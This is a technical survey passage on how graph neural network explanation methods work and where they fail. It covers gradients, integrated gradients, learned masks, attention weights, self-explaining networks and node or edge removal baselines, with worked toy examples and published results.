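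For networks built from ReLUs the expansion is less helpful. Such functions (at least in a GCN or GIN) consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Gradient times input is exactly right if no ReLU switches on or off on the way to zero, and can be badly wrong if one does. An exact formula from Ancona and colleagues covers both cases. For a single input $x_i$,

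$$R_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_i \to \alpha x_i} d\alpha.$$

The effect of removing an input is the input times the average derivative of the prediction with respect to it, taken as that input alone shrinks to zero. Gradient times input uses the derivative at the input's original value instead of the average.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also averages the derivative, but it scales all the inputs together. With a baseline of zero, the score for a neighbour is

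$$\text{IG}_v(u) = \sum_j x_{uj}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{uj}}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha.$$

The input scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps approximates the integral.

The toy network $y = \min(a+b+c,\,1)$ shows how these quantities differ. Each table cell lists the values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order.

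| Numbers at the neighbours | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Effect of zeroing each one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |

In the first row, the output is saturated (at its cap), so the plain gradient and the single removal effects are zero. Along the path of integrated gradients, the sum is $2\alpha$, so each derivative is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, which averages to 1/2. Integrated gradients thus splits the joint effect of $a$ and $b$, which together raise the output from 0 to 1.

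The second row stays below the cap, where the network is linear, and three of the four scores agree. The fourth, the gradient, is 1 even for $c$, which contributes nothing. This correctly describes the effect of a slight increase in $c$'s number, but using the gradient to rank removal effects would rank all three neighbours equally.

Plain gradients do worst in the third row, where derivatives of every order are zero at the input, yet zeroing $a$ halves the output. Integrated gradients gets the ranking right, although its score of 0.62 doesn't match the removal effect either. It also needs enough steps, because a single step at the actual input would give gradient times input again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore lists saturation as a failure of saliency, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with few steps.

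In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) prove that if a class score is linear in the features, zeroing any set of features lowers the score by the sum of their integrated gradients. They also claim that this covers any graph neural network with a linear readout, but a single ReLU before the readout can break the equality. The toy network has a linear readout, since it computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ from the sum $s$, yet in the first row zeroing $a$ has no effect even though $a$'s integrated gradient is 1/2.

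Their experiment is more encouraging. They added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, retrained the network and ranked all features by integrated gradients for that class. The artificial feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and second or third in the other two. The test assumes that the retrained network relied on this feature, which is likely because the feature correlates so strongly with the class. The test covers features used across a whole class, so it doesn't show that the method ranks a single target node's neighbours correctly.

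The straight path from zero has its critics. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls it ill-posed, because a graph is discrete and has no straight lines, and accumulates gradients along shortest paths between nodes instead. But if the edges stay fixed, the features are ordinary numbers, and scaling them is well defined. A stronger complaint is that a paper with every word at half strength is unlike anything in the training data. (Integrated gradients can also score edges, by scaling their weights, and then the result depends on whether the other coefficients readjust.)

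### Saturation in networks with known rules

It is hard to tell how much any of this matters in ordinary trained networks, because nobody knows for certain which nodes they use. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif, and the networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. The atoms an explainer should highlight are therefore known in advance.

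Each network came with two alternative readouts. One takes a maximum over atoms and can grow without limit, while the other is capped at 1, much like the toy network. The researchers measured how well each explainer ranked motif atoms above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Explainer | Maximum readout | Capped readout |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
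| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

Both versions detect the same motif. With the cap, the output for a molecule that contains the motif lies on a flat part of the function, so all the atoms tie with a gradient of zero. The maximum readout avoids this, but when a molecule contains several copies of the motif, the gradient reaches only one of them.

Integrated gradients also made mistakes. On one of the motifs with the capped readout, it ranked the atoms imperfectly for about 15% of molecules. On another, it scored a carbon outside the motif above some atoms inside it in two molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced one of these cases and found that scaling the carbon's features up from zero never changed the prediction. Integrated gradients makes the same mistake on the function $y = \min(2a + ab,\, 1)$. If $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, the output always equals $a$, so $b$ is irrelevant.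 When both are 1, integrated gradients still gives $b$ a score of about 0.09, because it averages over the whole path, including the stretch where the inputs are weak, the output is below the cap, and $b$ adds a little to it.

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding one of the networks with redundant layers that pass extra messages without changing its predictions on real molecules. The share of molecules that integrated gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%. They note that hand-built networks can't show how often this happens in trained ones. Still, two networks with the same predictions can get different gradient explanations, even when the predictions depend on the same nodes.

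### Scores that follow the shape of the graph

Some gradient scores don't depend on the predicted class. Xu and colleagues' influence score $I(v,u)$ uses the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each entry in $v$'s final state with respect to each feature of $u$. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives. Dividing $I(v,u)$ by its total over all nodes $u$ gives the influence distribution of $v$. A node can score highly even if it changes $v$'s state only in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

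The random-walk result for GCNs concerns the average of this distribution. Its proof uses the chain rule, which writes the Jacobian as a sum over all paths from $u$ to $v$. Each path contributes the averaging coefficients along it, the weight matrices of the layers, and a factor for whether its ReLUs are active. All nodes share the weight matrices, so these are the same for every path. If every path is also active with the same probability $\rho$, then for $k$ layers

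$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_v^{(k)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right] = \rho\; W_k \cdots W_1\; P_k(v \to u),$$

where $P_k(v \to u)$ is the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $v$ ends at $u$. Only this last factor depends on $u$, and the rest cancels in the normalization. (Strictly, the proof averages the derivatives first, whereas the score takes absolute values first.) For the original GCN, which doesn't take a plain average over neighbours, the result is nearly the same, particularly when $u$ and $v$ have similar degrees.

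Suppose a two-layer network counts each node as its own neighbour, and a target node has three other neighbours with no further links. A two-step random walk from the target ends at any given one of these three with probability 3/16, or about 0.19. If one of them had 98 further links, the probability of ending there would be 0.065. Neither probability depends on node features or on anything the network has learned.

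The same holds for the saliency map if we drop the ReLUs. Let $p_u$ be the combined weight of all walks between $u$ and $v$, and $\beta_j$ the weight that the network gives to feature $j$ for the predicted class. Then

$$M_v(u) = p_u \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_j |\beta_j|, \qquad \text{GI}_v(u) = p_u \sum_j \beta_j x_{uj}.$$

The saliency ranking depends only on $p_u$. A paper full of genetics terms and a blank page would get equal scores if they had the same position in the graph, even though zeroing the blank page's features would change nothing. Gradient times input distinguishes them.

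Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025) prove in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* that in a linear network with plain sums, normalized influence is the number of walks of a given length between two nodes, divided by the number of all walks that end at the target. Computing this ratio requires no training, and they use it to judge whether a graph's connections hinder the flow of information. However, a score that doesn't depend on the weights is of little use for explaining a trained model. Someone who presents a saliency map would therefore do well to show how it differs from a random walk on the same graph.

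Nonlinear networks deviate from the formula because ReLUs and attention weights respond to features. The difference may be small, since Xu and colleagues plotted influence in trained GCNs and found it close to the random walk. A low score also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) point to networks that learn to filter out messages, which reduces sensitivity but improves performance.

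### Deleting neighbours in order of saliency

Llorente and colleagues tested whether gradient scores identify the neighbours whose removal changes the prediction. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and scored every node within reach of each test paper. They then deleted these neighbours in steps of 10%, always keeping the test paper, and recorded the predictions.

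Their main measure, loyalty, is the share of targets whose predicted class is still the original one after a given percentage of deletions:

$$l_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat y_i^{(k)} = \hat y_i\big).$$

The original prediction need not be correct, since a mistake also has causes in the network. Deleting the highest-scoring neighbours first should make loyalty drop quickly. Inverse loyalty starts with the lowest-scoring ones and should stay high for as long as possible. Two further measures, the loyalty probabilities and their inverse, replace the share of unchanged classes with the average absolute change in the probability of the original class. Each becomes a single number, the area under the curve from no deletions to all of them. On Cora, for a GCN in which nodes also receive their own messages (self-loops), the results were:

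| Method | Loyalty (lower is better) | Inverse loyalty (higher is better) | Loyalty probabilities (higher is better) | Inverse loyalty probabilities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

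SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs. These variants can look very different on images, but here they score almost alike. Llorente and colleagues suspect this is because graph networks are shallow, which is plausible, since a two-layer network has only one set of ReLUs for guided backpropagation to treat differently. The variants would also agree if position in the graph largely determined the ranking, but the study didn't compare them with a random walk.

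GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn masks. With self-loops, GNNExplainer was best or tied for best on both measures of changed predictions, for every dataset and model. In the probability results, gradients were clearly better on the inverse measure, which tests how well a method finds neighbours that hardly matter, but GNNExplainer was level or slightly ahead at finding those that shift the probability most. Llorente and colleagues conclude from these probability results that gradients are better at measuring importance in general, which is a broader claim than the results support.

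The surprise came when they removed the self-loops. They deleted every neighbour with a saliency score above zero, and then, for comparison, every neighbour:

| Network without self-loops | Predictions unchanged after deleting neighbours with non-zero saliency | Predictions unchanged after deleting all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 61% | 17% |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 75% | 20% |
| GCN, PubMed | 76% | 43% |
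| GAT, Cora | 22% | 19% |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 31% | 20% |
| GAT, PubMed | 29% | 29% |

Many of the GCNs' predictions evidently depended on neighbours with a saliency of exactly zero. The paper's appendix explains how this can happen. Suppose target $i$ has a neighbour $j$ with no other links. In the first layer, $i$ sends its features to $j$. Without a self-loop, $j$'s new state contains only what came from $i$, and in the second layer $j$ sends this state back. None of $j$'s own features reach $i$, so $j$'s saliency is zero, but deleting $j$ removes a path through which $i$ uses its own features.

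The zero gradient is nevertheless correct. Node $j$'s features never reach the output, so replacing them would not change the prediction. The saliency map measures the effect of $j$'s features, while the deletion test also measures the effect of $j$'s presence as a relay. In a GAT, the receiving node's features help set its attention weights, so a relay with several neighbours can also affect the output through its own features. This may be why the gap was so much smaller there.

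Llorente and colleagues advise against all gradient methods in networks without self-loops, which goes further than their example requires. The derivative with respect to the *message* that $j$ sends in the second layer would generally be nonzero, so a score based on it could reveal the relay.

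## What learned masks, attention weights and built-in explanations measure

A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. A learned mask comes from searching many weakened versions of the graph, including ones far from the original, for a small part that preserves the prediction. Attention weights need no search because the network computes them while making its prediction, and some networks output an explanation along with every prediction. These scores measure different things, although they look alike when drawn as thick and thin edges.

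### How GNNExplainer finds a mask

The best-known mask method comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. To explain one prediction, it freezes the trained network and gives every edge $e$ within the target's reach an adjustable number. A sigmoid function turns this number into a weight $m_e$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the edge's entry in the table of connections. The method then looks for the weights that minimize

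$$-\log P(y \mid \text{masked graph}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_e m_e \;+\; \mu \sum_e H(m_e).$$

The first term is small if the network still gives a high probability to $y$, the class it originally predicted. The second penalizes the size of the explanation. The third uses the entropy of a weight, $H(m) = -m \ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so minimizing this term pushes weights towards 0 or 1. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties.

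The search uses gradient descent. It runs the network on the masked graph, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the total, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats. It then discards edges with low weights, and the remaining edges form the explanation. Fractional weights make the search feasible because it doesn't have to test every subgraph, and a neighbourhood with 30 edges has more than a billion. Ying and colleagues justify the fractional weights with an inequality that requires the network to be convex. They acknowledge that real networks are not convex, and rely on the search finding good solutions in practice.

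The toy network $y = \min(a+b+c,\,1)$ again has inputs 1, 1 and 0, and its output now represents the probability of the predicted class. With a mask, the output is $\min(m_a + m_b,\,1)$.

| Weights on $a$, $b$, $c$ | Output | Sum of weights | Sum of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

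If $\lambda$ is below 1, the size penalty brings $m_c$ down to 0 and $m_a + m_b$ down to 1, since anything above that adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. Only the entropy penalty determines how $a$ and $b$ share this weight, and it is zero only when one of them gets all of it. The best mask therefore keeps only one of the two neighbours in the explanation, although they play identical roles in the network. Which one the search keeps depends on where it starts.

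With a weight of 0.6, the network still receives 60% of the neighbour's message, so the neighbour hasn't been removed. The weight also depends on the penalty $\lambda$, so it isn't an effect size. Suppose $a$ is the only neighbour, the masked output is $m_a$, and removing $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Without the entropy term, the search minimizes $-\ln m_a + \lambda m_a$, and for $\lambda \geq 1$ the minimum is at $m_a = 1/\lambda$. The weight is 0.6 when $\lambda = 5/3$ and 0.4 when $\lambda = 5/2$, although removing $a$ has the same effect in both cases.

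Low weights are just as hard to interpret, because an edge that works against the predicted class gets a weight near zero, and so does an edge with no effect. Discarding low weights can also change the output that the search had preserved. If three neighbours each carry a 1, a weight of 1/3 on each preserves the output, but a cut-off at 0.5 removes all three.

Ying and colleagues motivate their method partly by removal: a node is a good counterfactual explanation if the prediction becomes much less probable without it. But their objective favours masks that preserve the prediction when little besides the explanation remains. Such a mask is evidence that a small part of the graph is sufficient for the prediction. In the toy network, it can give $a$ full weight even though removing $a$ alone changes nothing.

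### Learning masks across many graphs

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes PGExplainer, which replaces GNNExplainer's separate search for each prediction with a single trained network. For an edge between $i$ and $j$, this explanation network receives the final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the original network computed, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. If the prediction concerns a node $v$, it also receives $z_v$. During training, PGExplainer combines $\omega_{ij}$ with random noise to get an edge weight between 0 and 1, runs the original network on the weighted graph, and adjusts the explanation network to preserve the original predictions. The loss also contains a size penalty (*Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, 2022).

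PGExplainer thus intervenes many times during training, but not when it explains a new graph. It runs the original network once, on the unaltered graph, and predicts from the resulting states which edges matter. If the explanation network has learned a mere correlation, like the one between houses and trees, there is no rerun on an altered graph to reveal the error. But two neighbours with identical states always get the same $\omega$, so PGExplainer can't arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

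Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, found that PGExplainer produced good explanations for mutagenic molecules during the first 5 to 10 rounds of training, although its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations substantially worse. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the explainer selects features that happen to separate the training labels. Explanations were judged by how closely they matched the chemical groups that experts consider responsible, so part of the decline could also come from the network relying on other groups. Most real datasets have no such annotations to show when to stop training.

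### Fitting a statistical model to random changes

PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) works without gradients or fractional edges. It selects nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, reruns the network and records whether the prediction changed significantly. After many runs, it uses statistical tests to select the nodes whose records depend on the target's, then fits a Bayesian network to them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with their conditional probabilities.

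Changing several nodes at once can reveal what single removals miss. Suppose each neighbour in the toy network has an even chance of being set to zero. The output changes in half of the runs that zero $a$, because those runs also zero $b$, and in none of the runs that leave $a$ alone. The output's dependence on $a$ is therefore easy to detect, even though zeroing only $a$ never has an effect. However, the result depends on the replacement value. The average of the three numbers is 2/3, and replacing both $a$ and $b$ with it still leaves a sum above the cap, so PGM-Explainer would detect no dependence.

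When the target is a whole graph, a node's record only shows whether the method altered that node. Since the alterations are random, a dependence between the record and the prediction reflects an effect of the alteration. When the target is a node, each node's record also shows whether the network's prediction for that node changed. Suppose the target $t$ and another node $u$ share a neighbour $w$. Altering $w$ may change the predictions for both, so their records will depend on each other even if $u$'s features have no effect on the prediction for $t$. Here $w$ is a confounder, which the method introduces by recording changes in predictions as well as its own alterations.

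Vu and Thai give an example in which the target is a node in a planted motif. Their Bayesian network gives a 47.2% probability that the graph neural network predicts the target's original class, and 65.8% given what happened to another node in the motif. The difference measures how informative the other node's record is, not how much the target's prediction would change if someone altered only the other node.

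### Attention weights

An attention weight is the coefficient on one message in one layer (and, if there are several attention heads, in one head). How much the message matters also depends on what it contains and what later layers do with it. Suppose a node receives messages $x_u$ with weights $\alpha_u$, so that the aggregate is $m = \sum_u \alpha_u x_u$. If we remove neighbour $u$ and let the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again, the aggregate changes by

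$$m' - m = \frac{\alpha_u}{1-\alpha_u}\,(m - x_u).$$

If all the messages are the same, removing a neighbour and renormalising the remaining attention weights doesn't change the weighted average, even if that neighbour had a weight of 0.9. A neighbour with a small weight can have a larger effect if its message differs from the others.

Ying and colleagues also objected that an edge has the same attention weight for every target, although it may matter for one target and not for another. They averaged each edge's weights over all layers as a baseline, and found that GNNExplainer recovered planted motifs better. However, the attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, so the two methods were explaining different networks, which weakens the comparison.

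Another criticism of attention weights is that they are unstable. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, show that adding a few edges or a single node can change which neighbours have the highest weights. In their illustration, the prediction also changes, so a faithful explanation may well have to change too. Instability is mainly a problem when the weights change but the way the network reaches its prediction does not.

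The strongest case for attention is that most critics have combined the weights badly. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, propose a method called GATT that follows each message to the target. For every route by which an edge's message can arrive, GATT multiplies the attention weights along the route, and then it adds up the products. In their example, the message from node 40 to node 27, the target, can arrive directly in the second layer, with a weight of 0.25. It can also arrive in the first layer, with a weight of 0.9, after which node 27 passes it on to itself with a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is

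$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475.$$

Because the attention weights entering each node add up to 1, an edge's GATT score is the expected number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at the target and takes one step per layer, choosing each step with a probability equal to the attention weight. GATT is therefore specific to the target, which answers one of Ying and colleagues' objections. With equal attention weights, it would depend only on the shape of the graph, like the gradient scores that follow a random walk. It ignores what the messages contain and which class they make more likely.

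To test GATT, Shin and colleagues took 100 target nodes per dataset, weakened one edge at a time, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For two-layer networks with one attention head on Cora, the correlations between score and fall were:

| Score | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Average over layers | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Random | -0.01 | 0.00 |

The pattern is similar on the six other datasets, where GATT's correlation is between 0.69 and 0.88 for GAT and never above 0.27 for GATv2. Combining weights along routes is clearly better than averaging them, but the high correlation found for GAT does not hold for GATv2.

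The way Shin and colleagues weakened edges may explain part of the gap. They set an edge's raw attention score to zero before the softmax, to avoid giving the network an unnatural input. But if the raw score was negative, this raises the edge's weight. For example, if three neighbours all have a raw score of -1, each gets a weight of 0.33, and setting one score to zero raises that neighbour's weight to 0.58. GAT shrinks negative raw scores towards zero as its last step, so this increase should be mild. GATv2 applies its last multiplication after the shrinking, so its raw scores can be strongly negative, and the edge's weight may rise much more. Shin and colleagues leave a systematic analysis of different attention designs to future work.

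### Networks that output their own explanation

All the methods so far explain a finished network. A self-explaining network instead has two parts, which train together. An extractor $e$ reads the whole graph and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction from that subgraph alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

Since the classifier sees nothing else, the selected subgraph seems guaranteed to contain the reason for the prediction.

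Three designs show how the selection can work. Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), introduced by Miao and colleagues, gives each edge a probability $p$ of being kept in each training pass. A penalty, $p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$, is zero when $p$ equals a preset value $r$. If $r = 0.5$, the penalty for an edge that is always kept is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training should push $p$ toward 1 only for edges that improve the predictions. SMGNN penalizes the size and entropy of its explanations, much as GNNExplainer does. DIR keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring nodes.

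Early tests of other self-explaining designs were discouraging. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One network classified graphs with planted motifs perfectly, but it misclassified 59% of them when given only its own explanations, and 50% when given random subgraphs. This network compares inputs with stored prototypes and then translates the matches back into nodes and edges. This translation may lose information.

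The size penalty can favour explanations that are sufficient but not necessary. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that under idealized conditions, GSAT and similar networks achieve the lowest loss exactly when each explanation is the smallest subgraph that still gets the right label. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph contains any edge at all. For a graph with many edges, the best explanation is a single edge, which is fully sufficient but has a necessity of zero, because removing it does not change the prediction. For tasks that depend on the presence of a motif, however, the smallest such subgraph is the motif itself, or one copy of it.

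Their proof assumes that the classifier labels every subgraph by the rule of the task, so that a subgraph with an edge counts as "has an edge". Nothing in the training forces the classifier to do that. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show what can happen when it doesn't. They define an anchor set as a collection of nodes $z_y$, one for each class $y$, that *all* occur in *every* graph. The presence of these nodes therefore carries no information about the class. Let $\phi(G)$ be the true label of graph $G$, and consider the network

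$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y.$$

The theorem is that this network achieves the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three related designs. It assumes that labels follow a fixed rule, the extractor marks each node as either in or out, and an explanation can't be empty. Every prediction is correct because the extractor computes the label from the whole graph and encodes it for the classifier in its choice of node. The explanation contains one node, the fewest allowed, so the penalty is also as low as possible.

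One example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, each with one isolated green node and one isolated violet node added. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes and selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

Suppose a graph has seven blue nodes, five red ones, one green and one violet. The explanation is the violet node, and the prediction is "positive". Recolouring three blue nodes red switches the explanation to the green node and the prediction to "negative", even though the green and violet nodes are unchanged. The numbers of blue and red nodes caused the prediction, but they never appear in the explanation. The choice of which colour goes with which prediction is also arbitrary. If the extractor and classifier both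 swap green and violet, every explanation changes but the predictions stay the same.

The theorem shows that such solutions exist but not that training finds them, so Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN normally, with settings that favour small explanations. On the red-and-blue graphs, SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, it highlighted background pixels. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, but DIR showed similar behaviour on graphs made from sentences. When it had to keep only 10% of the nodes, it classified 82.5% of the graphs correctly while highlighting punctuation and common function words.

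Other combinations did better, with GSAT finding the digits in the images and SMGNN highlighting emotional words in the sentences. On those same sentences, GSAT returned the entire graph, which is sufficient but uninformative. The outcome thus depends on the design, the data and the strength of the penalty, and users can't tell from high accuracy which kind of explanation they are getting. Someone who controls the training can also plant misleading explanations.

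### Explaining an explanation

Researchers can check a self-explaining network by giving it its own explanation as input and seeing whether it selects the same edges again. Often it doesn't, and Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the discrepancy to message passing in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The extractor scores an edge using the states of its two nodes, and those states depend on messages from the surrounding graph. Weakening the surrounding edges changes these messages and therefore the scores.

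This doesn't explain why some scores barely move. Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some edges a stable signal, high or low, from their own nodes' features, while the other edges' scores depend mostly on their surroundings. They tested this on SMGNN with planted motifs. With a weak size penalty, motif edges stayed largely stable, and other edges' scores tended to change more when the scores around them did. With the strongest penalty, motif edges also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. These correlations fit the hypothesis but don't identify the signal itself.

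They use the inconsistency to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ on the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, below an edge that stays at 0.8. The correction improved agreement with annotated explanations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computing time. That is an improvement in plausibility. On their measure of faithfulness, which checks whether the prediction survives on the explanation alone, the results were mixed.

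A perfectly stable explanation can still be irrelevant. Suppose the extractor in the red-and-blue example selects the green node and then receives only that node as input. Both colour counts are now zero, so blue nodes do not outnumber red ones and the extractor selects the green node again.

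## What it means to remove an edge, a message or a node

Anyone who wants to check one of these scores will sooner or later remove a neighbour and rerun the network. There are several ways to do it: delete the node, delete its edge to the target, set its features to zero, or leave the graph alone and block the message. In the toy network, which adds up the numbers 1, 1 and 0 from $a$, $b$ and $c$, all of these have the same effect. If the network averages the numbers instead, they don't:

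| What happens to the neighbour | Output if it happens to $a$ | Output if it happens to $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Its node or edge disappears | 1/2 | 1 |
| Its message becomes zero | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Its number becomes 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Its number becomes the average, 2/3 | 5/9 | 8/9 |

Silencing $c$ doesn't change the output, since its message is already zero. Deleting it raises the average from 2/3 to 1, because the network now divides by two neighbours instead of three. The two methods also rank $a$ and $c$ in opposite orders. Deleting $c$ changes the output twice as much as deleting $a$, but only $a$ has an effect when silenced.

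For edges, the main choice is between structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes degrees, normalization and attention. Message suppression sets the message on the edge to zero and leaves the graph and all other coefficients unchanged.

### Nodes, edges and directions

In a one-layer network, zeroing a neighbour's features has the same effect as removing its message, as long as zero features produce a zero message. In a deeper network, a neighbour with zeroed features can still affect the prediction by relaying information from other nodes, like the relay nodes Llorente and colleagues described in GCNs without self-loops.

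Deleting a node removes all its edges, including those that don't lead to the target. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) gives the result for a simplified GCN that has no nonlinearities between its layers. If the matrix $S$ contains the coefficients of all the edges and $X$ the node features, then deleting node $i$ from a $k$-layer network changes the final states by

$$\big(S_{-i}^{\,k} - S^{\,k}\big)X,$$

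where $S_{-i}$ contains the coefficients recomputed without $i$'s edges. Every neighbour of $i$ now has a lower degree, so coefficients change even on edges that never touched $i$. In this formula, node $i$ stays in the graph with only its self-loop. The other nodes are unaffected by its presence, but a readout that adds up all the nodes would still count it, so the formula doesn't quite describe deletion when the target is a whole graph.

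Direction also matters, because message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one each way. Suppose a one-layer GCN has a target $v$ that carries 0 and three neighbours that carry 1, 1 and 0 and have no other links. As before, each neighbour gets a coefficient of about 0.35, so the aggregate is about 0.71. Let $a$ be one of the neighbours that carry 1. Suppressing the message from $v$ to $a$ does not affect $v$, because nothing $v$ sends to $a$ can come back within one layer. Deleting the arc from $v$ to $a$ can affect $v$ if the implementation counts incoming arcs as the degree. In that case, $a$'s degree falls from 2 to 1, the coefficient on its message to $v$ rises to 0.5, and the aggregate rises to about 0.85.

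### What to put in a neighbour's place

Many methods keep the graph intact and overwrite the features of the nodes they treat as absent. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero because graph networks are sensitive to changes in structure. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also keeps the graph and replaces the features of absent nodes with a chosen baseline.

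Setting a node's features to zero is not always a natural way to remove it. In Cora, a paper with all-zero features contains none of the 1,433 words in the vocabulary, which is odd but imaginable. In the Mutagenicity dataset, an atom's 14 features mark which element it is, so an all-zero vector describes an atom of no element. A vector of ones would describe an atom that is every element at once, and the average over a molecule would describe a blend of its elements.

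Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, tried all three baselines on small Mutagenicity molecules, using a GIN. Across different sets of overwritten atoms, the standard deviation of the class score was about 0.20 with the average, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. The large spread with ones makes sense because a GIN sums the messages from neighbouring atoms, and an atom with every feature set to one sends a much larger message than a real atom.

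Heidari and Rabusseau describe Shapley values as robust to the choice of baseline because their fast approximation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.976 with the exact values for all three baselines. But each comparison used the same baseline for the approximate and exact values, so it shows that the approximation works for each baseline, not that the three baselines give an atom similar scores. They also treat the baseline and the masking scheme as decisions that define what the Shapley values measure, which is the safer reading.

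Research on images and tables has not found a baseline that works everywhere. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) requires the baseline to be neutral, meaning that it lies on the model's decision boundary, and reviews studies in which zero baselines gave poor or unreliable results. A graph of blank nodes may not be neutral in this sense, because a network may classify it confidently. Zero baselines also bias scores towards neighbours with large feature values. In the averaging network, $c$ can never get any credit, because its feature is already zero and overwriting it with zero changes nothing.

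An average baseline behaves more like deletion. If $n$ neighbours have an average value of $m$, deleting neighbour $u$, whose value is $x_u$, shifts the average by $(m - x_u)/(n-1)$, and replacing $x_u$ with $m$ shifts it by $(m - x_u)/n$. Both methods rank the neighbours in the same order, and the shifts are nearly equal when $n$ is large.

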